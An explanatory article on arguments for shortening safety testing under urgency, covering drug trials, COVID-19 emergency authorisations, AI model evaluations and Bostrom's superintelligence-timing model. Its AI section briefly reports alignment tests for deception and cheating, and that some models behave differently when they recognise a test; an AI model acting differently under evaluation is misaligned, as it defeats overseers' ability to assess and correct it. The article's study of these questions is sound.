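# Urgency as a reason to shorten safety testing, in medicine and in AI

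## What is validation, and what does an argument from urgency ask to change?

Validation means finding out whether a product does what its makers hope and what harm it does. Drug companies run trials before they sell a medicine, and AI developers test a model before they release it. Each trial or test is a validation step, which can take anywhere from days to years. An urgency argument is an argument for shortening, postponing or dropping a validation step because delay would do harm or a deadline is near.

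Doctors and officials made arguments of this kind for drugs and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who expect very powerful AI systems soon make them about AI. Often the untested product is itself a safety measure, such as a vaccine, a diagnostic test, or a filter that stops an AI model from helping to build a weapon. The argument therefore deserves careful consideration, because people go without the protection while it is being tested.

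### The path of a drug or vaccine

A new drug takes 10 to 12 years on average to get from the laboratory to the US market, according to Cassidy, Dever and colleagues (2020), in *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*. The work starts with chemistry and animals. Researchers normally dose two species, a rodent and something larger, to find the highest dose the animals tolerate and the highest dose that does them no visible harm. Those figures help them choose a starting dose for people. No animal can show whether the human body will respond the same way, so trials in people follow, in three phases. The US drug regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide, gives the usual dimensions:

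| Phase | People | Length | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Most candidates fail, though the shares are rough. Multiplying them gives 6 or 7 drugs in 100 getting through all three phases, while Cassidy and colleagues cite estimates from studies of 9.6 to 13.8 in 100 for eventual approval.

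In phase 1, researchers raise the dose step by step, usually in healthy volunteers, and watch for acute side effects. In phase 2, they treat patients who have the disease and look for short-term side effects and the first signs of benefit. To get an answer quickly, they often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival. For a vaccine, the surrogate is the immune response. Researchers need a phase 3 trial, with thousands of volunteers, to count how many people fall ill.

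Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug against heart disease, shows that better cholesterol levels don't always mean better health. In phase 2, it raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended. In phase 3, more than 15,000 patients took either torcetrapib or a placebo, along with a standard statin. Torcetrapib improved cholesterol levels again, but the patients taking it were 58% more likely to die. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) includes this case among drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked promising in phase 2. In phase 3, fourteen of them failed on effectiveness, one on safety and seven on both. FDA staff picked the cases to illustrate a point, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

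Phase 3 trials get much of their power from the control group, the people in the trial who do not get the treatment and against whom researchers measure its effect. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random, so that age and other illnesses are spread about evenly. Where they can, they also keep patients and doctors from knowing who got what, so that hope does not bias the results. An early study of the antiviral remdesivir had no control group. Cassidy and colleagues recount that 36 of its 53 patients with severe COVID-19 improved and 7 died. Nobody could tell whether that was a good result, because nobody knew how the same patients would have fared on ordinary care.

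After the trials, the regulator reviews the results, which takes 6 to 10 months for a drug. The FDA's *Step 4* explains that specialists each review their own part of the application, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A company cannot credibly inspect itself for such misconduct. Vaccines need a further check, because a trial of well-made doses cannot reveal a badly made batch. Under the rules in the FDA's *Vaccine Development*, manufacturers test every batch for purity, potency and sterility, and may not ship it until the agency releases it.

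Some harms are too rare for testing before approval to detect reliably. If a side effect affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. This gives the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends: if none of *n* patients suffers the harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. If 3,000 patients take a drug without suffering the harm, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean up to 10,000 cases once ten million people take the drug. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, researchers would have to treat 300,000 people before approval. They don't do this even when there is no urgency, so regulators rely on post-release monitoring, which tracks harms once a product is in general use. The late discovery of a rare harm therefore doesn't prove that testing was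 rushed.

### The rough counterpart in AI

AI developers don't follow a standard sequence of testing phases. They describe what they test in system cards, the long safety reports released with new models.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, something seriously harmful. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five evaluations of hacking ability, plus testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Opus 5 had improved at finding software flaws but was far behind the company's stronger Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Developers use this kind of detail to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be.

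Testers check separately whether the safeguards hold by playing the attacker and trying to get the blocked help anyway. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, except that Fable has classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous use. An evaluation of the model without classifiers therefore covers both, but finding out how much safer Fable is requires testing the classifiers.

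Alignment tests check whether a model deceives its users, cheats at its tasks or does damage without being asked to. Anthropic's April 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview drew on pilot use, an automated audit of the model's behaviour and outside testers, according to the summary *Section 4a*. The company judged the model the best-aligned it had released, but also probably its greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. A good alignment result therefore does not make capability tests redundant. Anthropic kept the model from general release because its capabilities had jumped, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

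The fourth element is outside review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5, and its findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's. Outsiders can catch problems that a developer overlooks or would rather not see, but their reach is limited. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They count twelve companies, including Anthropic, that have written frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Such frameworks often contain if-then commitments, which are promises to add specified safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated capability.

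Unlike drugs, some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in it, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Because of this ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness, running the same test for longer may not reveal more about the model. Safety assessments can also change later, as they do with drugs. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

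### The premises of the urgency argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The decisive event is near.
2. Delay costs more than error.
3. The measure probably works.
4. The test cannot finish in time, or people can do it later.

Therefore people should use the measure now. Any of the four premises can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one rarely supports another.

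Premise 1 is a short timeline claim, meaning that something decisive, such as a pandemic wave or very powerful AI, will arrive soon. Waves sometimes fade early and forecasts can be off by years, in which case there was time for the test. Even if the forecast is right, a virus's arrival date has no bearing on whether a given drug stops it.

Premise 2 depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A dying patient with no other treatment may lose little by taking a drug that turns out to be useless. The WHO's *How are vaccines developed and produced?* (2025) points out that vaccines must meet a high safety standard because they are given to healthy people. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which slow action on AI may expose citizens to harm, but action without technical understanding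 may be badly designed. Developers face a similar dilemma. Anthropic, for example, argues that if it paused, less responsible rivals could take the lead.

People tend to take premise 3 for granted, but trial results give it little support. About one in six patients in phase 2 cancer trials received a therapy that regulators went on to approve, according to Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies that are ultimately approved* (2025), and those drugs had already passed phase 1. A good theory of how a drug works helps less than one might think, since most of the products in the FDA's 22 cases had one. Still, "probably" is sometimes justified. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, a surrogate endpoint, and national death rates later fell sharply as doctors began using it.

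Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that a proper trial cannot be run in an emergency. London and Kimmelman (2020), in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, quote this claim as "in critical situations, large randomized controlled trials are not always feasible or ethical", and they reject the conclusion that a crisis excuses weaker research. Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, reports that they recommend shared trials that test several treatments side by side. The second claim is that the test can wait. US emergency use authorization (EUA) allows for this by permitting an unapproved product in a declared emergency if it "may be effective". But London and Kimmelman warn that doctors who hand out an unproven drug may interfere with recruitment to the trial that would show whether it works.

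Premises 3 and 4 are also in some tension. The FDA notes that a smaller or shorter trial may be enough when a drug produces a dramatic improvement. So the more confident someone is that the benefit is large, the harder it is to argue that no test could finish in time. Premise 4 is strongest for measures with a modest benefit, which may be well worth having but need a big trial to detect.

### Five ways to save time

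Suppose all four premises hold. The conclusion is still vague, because there are five quite different ways to make validation quicker.

People can cut waiting time, during which nobody is learning anything. The FDA has 30 days to review an application to begin human trials. A reviewer who reads it just as carefully in the first week saves three weeks without changing the trial that follows.

Developers and governments can overlap steps that normally run one after another. According to the WHO, developers of COVID-19 vaccines worked on several phases in parallel. A government can also pay for factories before the results are in, though it wastes the money if the vaccine fails. Overlapping trials can put volunteers at some extra risk, since the later trial starts before the earlier one is complete, but researchers still collect all the data.

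Regulators can shrink testing by requiring fewer trials. In February 2026 the FDA made one main trial its default requirement for a new drug, where it had historically relied on two. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced the change; Makary was then the agency's commissioner. They report that an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They defend the change by arguing that companies rarely test inert substances now, that biological evidence can make up for the missing second trial, and that two badly designed trials are worth less than one good one. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one was already the most common number of studies behind an approval from 2017 onward. But a second trial sometimes shows that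 the first result was a fluke. When researchers tried a capsaicin skin patch on nerve pain from HIV, the first of two similar controlled trials found significant relief and the second did not. The FDA's advisers concluded in 2012 that there was no substantial evidence that the patch worked for that pain.

Urgency can be a reason to postpone a test until after release. Under accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug in the US on early evidence, often an effect on a surrogate endpoint, on condition that a later confirmatory trial tests whether the drug helps patients. Until that trial is finished, patients take the drug without confirmation that it helps them.

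Another way to shorten testing is to drop a test, which need not be reckless if other evidence can take its place. For example, the FDA may let human trials of a vaccine begin without further toxicology studies if it already has good data on a closely related vaccine. If there is no such evidence, nobody finds out what the dropped test would have shown.

People who argue from urgency rarely specify which of the five changes they want. "We cannot wait for the usual process" is as good a reason for paying for a factory early as it is for skipping the control group. Paying for a factory early doesn't reduce what testing can show, but without a control group, the results from the 53 remdesivir patients could not settle whether the drug worked.

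## When is it worth acting before the test is finished?

A test is useful if its result could change what people do. The value of information is how much better people can expect to do if they see the result before they choose. If doctors would give a drug whatever a trial showed, the trial has no value for their patients. If a bad result would stop them, the trial may save many lives, and anyone who wants to skip it has to show that the delay would do more harm than the trial would prevent.

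### An example with a drug

Suppose a million people will catch a disease, and doctors have an untested drug for it. There is a 20% chance that the drug saves 10 of every 1,000 patients who take it, a 30% chance that it kills 5 of every 1,000, and a 50% chance that it does nothing. A trial would show which is true, but 100,000 people will fall ill before the results arrive and 900,000 afterwards.

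On average, the drug saves a net 0.5 lives per 1,000 patients (0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 5), which seems to be a reason to use it now. The table gives the average number of lives saved under three policies.

| Policy | First 100,000 patients | Next 900,000 patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone and never learn | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Treat nobody until a small trial reports | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
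| Treat a random half, then act on the result | 25 | 1,800 | 1,825 |

The trial helps so much because doctors can drop the drug if it turns out to kill people. Without a trial, later patients gain an average of 2 lives per 1,000 from the chance that the drug works and lose 1.5 from the chance that it is harmful. A trial keeps the gain and prevents the loss, so the value of its information is 1,350 lives over 900,000 patients.

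Treating a random half of the early patients is a little better than making them all wait, and the untreated half serves as the control group. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 drugs used a similar design. Treating all of the early patients would save another 25 lives on average. But it would leave no control group, so the gain of 1,350 lives among later patients would be lost.

The example makes trials look more useful than they are in one respect, because it assumes that the trial always gives the right answer and that doctors always act on it.

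### When the deadline comes first

Now suppose the epidemic moves faster and all one million patients fall ill before the trial finishes. Waiting for the results saves nobody in this epidemic, while treating everyone still saves 500 people on average.

But a nearer deadline does not make the drug any better. If the chance of harm were 40% instead of 30%, treating everyone would save no lives on average, no matter how little time was left.

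Deadlines rarely remove all of a trial's value. With these numbers, a trial that treats a random half of the early patients is worth running as long as its results arrive before about 857,000 of the million have fallen ill. The cutoff is this late because each early patient in the trial gives up very little on average, while each later patient gains a lot from the results. The early patients give up little because the untested drug is only barely worth taking.

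A faster but less accurate test may also be available. Suppose a quick trial gives a result after 200,000 patients, but wrongly rejects a working drug 20% of the time and wrongly passes a harmful one 10% of the time. Treating half of the patients during the quick trial and then following its result saves 1,210 lives on average. That is well below 1,825, but more than twice as many as treating everyone with no trial. So showing that the usual test is too slow does not show that no test is worth running.

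### How strict should the test be?

By convention, researchers usually design a trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck and a drug that works has about an 80% chance of passing. They use much the same figures for a mild illness as for a fatal one. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) traces the figures to other industries, particularly manufacturing. Patients may die if a regulator rejects a good cancer drug, whereas a factory that throws away a good part loses only some money.

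Their alternative is to choose the combination of trial size and pass mark that does patients the least harm on average. They assume that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and they give each possibility a starting probability. They then use US figures for how much harm each disease does to estimate how much each mistake would harm patients, counting both people in the trial and those who fall ill later.

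The best threshold varies widely between diseases. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, published by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat in 2019, puts it at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times looser than the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the paper's best threshold is tighter than the standard, at 1.2% to 1.5%. The 2015 version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

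This is a good argument for accepting weaker evidence when patients have little to lose, but a looser threshold also lets more useless drugs through. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate drugs work and trials detect 80% of those, so 16 working drugs pass. At the standard threshold, 2 of the 80 useless drugs also pass. At 27.9%, the 2015 figure for pancreatic cancer, about 22 useless drugs pass, and most of the approved drugs would be useless. Patients with advanced pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept that, since about 1% of them survive five years, but people with a treatable illness probably shouldn't.

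The model also does not support skipping the trial. It includes a control group and a threshold for every disease, and Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that a drug for 100,000 future patients needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000. Severity and urgency are therefore separate considerations. A severe disease justifies a looser threshold, but when many future patients will take a drug, it is worth learning more about it first.

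People distrust the starting probabilities in such models most, because they can look like somebody's opinion. The FDA has since drafted guidance on using these methods in trials. According to *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the agency describes the starting probability as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief. Researchers already use such information to decide how many patients a conventional trial needs.

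### Choices that nobody can undo

Doctors in the example could stop prescribing the drug once they knew it was harmful, but some choices can't be reversed. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people should be more reluctant to make a permanent choice if they expect to learn more later. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of wild land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but it can't get the valley back after building. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and a simple average of the outcomes leaves it out.

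*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies should adopt AI, draws on the same idea. A firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before it makes an investment it can't reverse. Likewise, in the drug example, treating all 100,000 early patients would save 50 lives on average, but it is still a mistake because it removes the chance to run the trial.

The model also allows a middle course between waiting and committing, which is to run a limited pilot, such as treating a random half of the patients, and decide afterwards. But waiting or piloting keeps the choice open only if the possible loss is limited and someone will make a real decision later. Officials who release a drug "provisionally" but would never withdraw it have already committed.

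Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because patients who die during a trial cannot benefit from its results. When a disease kills quickly, delay may therefore rule out as many options as action does.

### Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this point about when to launch an AI far more capable than people. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. His reason is that everyone now alive is going to die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

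His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and counts only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is *x*, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

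That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In the second model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400), and safety work reduces the risk at rate *r*. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that these two effects balance when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. If it removes half each year, the best time is when the risk reaches about 3%.

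The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* turn this into waiting times:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
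| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast and very slow progress on safety both favour a fairly early launch. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon finished. If it is very slow, people would die during a delay that hardly reduces the risk. A long wait makes sense when the starting risk is high and safety work is steady but not quick.

Other assumptions also lengthen the wait. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% progress a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. A breakthrough against ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would also reduce what people lose by waiting.

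Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant speed. He expects the fastest progress just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and diminishing returns after that. In this version, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full release, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks extra time does the most good just before release, so anyone who cites the paper as a reason to skip final testing misreads it.

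Bostrom also models safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't initially know whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new test whenever safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20% risk of killing everyone passes four times in five. Even these crude tests improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though never by more than 3.6%. In one scenario, testing doubled the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brought the launch forward by about two years at slightly higher risk. Bostrom says the gain depends on decision-makers being willing to change their plans in response to the results.

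He does not recommend a policy. The models leave out the risks that a real pause could come too early, push development into less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

### How fast does safety research work?

The waiting times depend heavily on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out what happens if a regulator must set the rules without knowing that speed. Gan borrows a scenario in which 18 months of full-speed development carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator wants to hold the risk to around 1% a month and delay development by no more than 12 months.

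Without further safety work, the risk from the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months, which seems to fit within the 30 months the regulator has. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

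Gan also describes a plan that needs only slightly better productivity than this minimum. The company does safety research first and then develops its models along the original path, a fixed number of months late. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years. These numbers rest on one group's guesses about AI risk, so they are not a forecast. They do show that a year's delay could either make us safer or be wasted, depending on productivity, which people on both sides are guessing.

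### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's critics mostly object to his choice of whose lives to count. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argued that counting only existing people settles the answer in advance, because if future generations don't matter and only AI can offer very long lives, then of course people should gamble on it. He added that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in risking everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had acted on it, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

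Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics, and so is worth working out separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who may exist in thousands of years. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding whether humanity ends. That seems right, and it matters a great deal to the result because, as Bostrom notes, when future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

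In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that carries on after them. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out.

The averaging raises a further problem. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of disaster can also stand for the share of people who die. Under that reading, the first model would count it as worthwhile to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept this, even though it raises the average lifespan.

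In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked for humanity's. He thinks AI companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but Bostrom said in the online discussion that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and may still want an analysis of the odds.

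The total risk also depends on how often people take the gamble. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in return for AI's benefits. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a company might apply such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance that humanity has survived them all is below one half. Bostrom's simple model has a single launch, so it doesn't cover this accumulated risk.

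### The check on whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a decision of this kind while building the first atomic bomb. They asked whether the explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

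Nobody could safely test this at full scale, so the physicists calculated. For the fire to spread, each newly heated layer of air would have to gain more energy from nuclear reactions than it lost as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger. They did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The safety margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those they were planning could have produced such heat.

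The United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945. Forecasters expected better weather two days later, but officials chose the 16th because President Truman needed the result for the Potsdam conference with Stalin.

Opinions differ on how settled the ignition question was. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the calculations had settled it. Häggström points to the last sentence of the official report, which calls the argument complex, notes a lack of experimental support and says that further work is "highly desirable". He presents the report as if it came before the test, but it is dated 1946. The physicists had made their calculations earlier and wrote them up in this form afterwards.

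The physicists' best defence is that more measurements would probably not have changed the decision. They had assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily, so a real measurement was more likely to widen the safety margin than to narrow it. In the terms of the drug example, the information had little value. But this defence only works if the calculation had no serious mistake in it, and the useful way to check that was to have other experts review it before the test. When a mistake could end humanity, even a small chance of one is serious. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk to the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that such calculations should settle a decision alone.

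Postponing a test until after release makes sense only if people can still act on the results. A report finished in 1946 could still help people who wanted to build bigger bombs, but it came too late to protect anyone from the first one.

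## What happened when COVID-19 drugs were authorised before controlled trials?

In spring 2020, hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients, and no trial had yet shown that any drug worked against the disease. US regulators went on to authorise two treatments, hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma, before anyone had finished a large controlled trial of either. Britain's health service discouraged doctors from using unproven drugs outside trials and asked them to enrol patients instead. The British RECOVERY trial tested both treatments, and its results help to show what the US regulators got right and wrong.

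### What "may be effective" means in law

The first emergency use authorization (EUA) was for an anthrax vaccine in 2004 (Knowlson, Byrne and colleagues, *The evidence base for emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 treatments*, 2023). The FDA can issue an EUA only if it concludes that it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, 2021).

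The FDA has to consider all the scientific evidence, including controlled trials "if available". It can therefore authorise a drug that nobody has tested against a control group.

Patients in an emergency can usually still get a drug that has no emergency use authorisation (EUA), because researchers can give it to them in a trial. Researchers need less evidence to start a trial than the FDA needs to issue an EUA. Experts only have to be unsure whether the drug is better than ordinary care.

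The FDA can revoke an emergency use authorisation (EUA) when the product no longer meets the conditions. In principle, an EUA therefore only postpones the decisive test, which somebody still has to run.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 BARDA, a US government agency that develops medicines for emergencies, asked the FDA for an emergency use authorisation (EUA) for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two closely related old malaria drugs. The FDA issued the EUA the same day, for hospital patients who could not take part in a trial.

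The evidence for chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine was thin. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China said that patients recovered better on chloroquine than those in an unspecified comparison group. French researchers reported that 20 patients on hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days than untreated patients, but they had not assigned patients to the groups at random. In its letter of authorisation, which Knowlson and colleagues quote, the FDA described the evidence as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series".

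There was still a reasonable case for the decision. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects from long experience, and guidelines in China and Korea already included them. American doctors were prescribing them so widely that it had become hard to ensure a supply for trials and patients with other illnesses, such as lupus. The EUA let the government release drugs from the national stockpile to hospitals, where staff could monitor patients' hearts.

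The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. It gave several reasons in its letter and memo of that date, beginning with the dose (FDA, 2020). Laboratory researchers had measured what concentration of the drug in the fluid around infected cells would stop the virus. Early papers compared that figure with the drug's high concentration in lung tissue, which made the usual doses look ample. They should have compared it with the concentration of free drug outside the cells, which would be far too low at the authorised doses, and a dose large enough to work would have been toxic.

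A randomised trial of 150 people found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any faster. US guidelines also began to advise against using the drug outside trials. In the RECOVERY trial, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 on usual care. The difference could be due to chance, because the result was compatible with anything from a 2% lower to a 26% higher death rate, but that range ruled out a benefit large enough to matter.

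The FDA also cited 109 reports of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal, in people who took either drug for COVID-19. Most of these patients were also taking another medicine that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs, so the agency could not calculate a rate. It reviewed 385 reports of side effects, and only five mentioned use under the EUA, so most of the known harm cannot be blamed on the authorisation.

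An earlier dose check would have helped prevent the mistake by removing the main reason for expecting the drug to fight the virus. The check needed no patients. The FDA's reviewers did it by rereading papers that the agency had relied on in March, but they submitted their analysis 48 days after the authorisation. They acknowledged that the check could not exclude a benefit through the immune system, so a trial was still necessary. RECOVERY had enrolled its first patient nine days before the authorisation, and its investigators announced the hydroxychloroquine result on 5 June, so waiting for a clear answer would have delayed the decision by ten weeks.

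Treating patients under the EUA produced almost no information. By 22 May the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses to state and local authorities. Doctors were supposed to report what happened to each patient, but BARDA had received outcomes for only 1,763, of whom 31.7% had died. That death rate is higher than in either group in RECOVERY, but the American patients may already have been sicker, and they had no control group. The evidence that ended the American authorisation came largely from British patients who had agreed to be randomised.

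Hydroxychloroquine also took up much research effort. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials by 9 April 2020, and 110 of them were testing hydroxychloroquine on its own. McLean, Rashan and colleagues (2022), in *The fragmented COVID-19 therapeutics research landscape*, counted 418 studies of it registered by May 2021, twice as many as for convalescent plasma. The EUA can't have caused most of the early rush, since it was only 12 days old on 9 April and half of the trials were in China. Still, there was a lot of duplication. London and Kimmelman, in a passage quoted in *Back to WHAT?*, counted more than 18 trials in North America alone that together sought over 75,000 patients. RECOVERY settled whether the drug worked for hospital patients with a trial of 4,674 people.

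### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma comes from the blood of people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. Doctors have tried treatments of this kind since the 1890s. In spring 2020, a US "expanded access" programme began offering plasma to COVID-19 patients outside trials, and more than 94,000 people eventually received it. The programme had no untreated group. In August 2020, the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation (EUA) for plasma in hospital patients.

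The main evidence for convalescent plasma came from comparing patients who received plasma with different antibody levels. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023) describe this evidence in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*. They are partly defending their own research, because Joyner was the first author of the original study. Researchers measured antibodies in plasma left over from the transfusions of about 3,000 patients. Patients who had received more antibodies were less likely to die. The FDA repeated the analysis with a different antibody test and got much the same result. Among patients who were treated early and were not on ventilators, there were over a third fewer deaths with high-antibody plasma than with low-antibody plasma.

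The comparison of strong and weak plasma was much better evidence than the FDA had for hydroxychloroquine. Nobody at the bedside knew how strong a bag was, so doctors could not have given the strong plasma to the healthier patients. But everyone in the comparison received plasma, so strong plasma might do better either because it helps or because weak plasma does harm.

Officials then misstated the result. At the announcement, the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. He corrected this the next day. The 35% was a relative reduction in deaths. If 14 of every 100 patients given weak plasma die, a 35% reduction means that about 9 die with strong plasma, so about 5 more survive. Even that comparison is with weak plasma, not ordinary care.

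In RECOVERY's plasma comparison, the largest later trial, about 24% of patients died within 28 days, with or without plasma (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021, *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*). Knowlson and colleagues found 17 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. Nine of them reported fewer deaths with plasma, but all seven that included at least eight randomised trials found no significant effect. In December 2021 the World Health Organization advised against using plasma for COVID-19.

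### Did the plasma authorisation save lives?

Paneth and colleagues think it did, and that "many Americans are alive today" because of it. Their letter replies to Knowlson and colleagues, who had reviewed the emergency use authorisations for eight COVID-19 treatments and suggested that such authorisations may discourage people from joining trials.

Paneth and colleagues reply that the review's own figures support the opposite conclusion. Journals published two randomised trials of plasma before its EUA and 18 afterwards. For all eight treatments combined, they published more than four times as many randomised trials after the EUAs as before. Paneth and colleagues infer that EUAs encouraged research by drawing attention to promising treatments.

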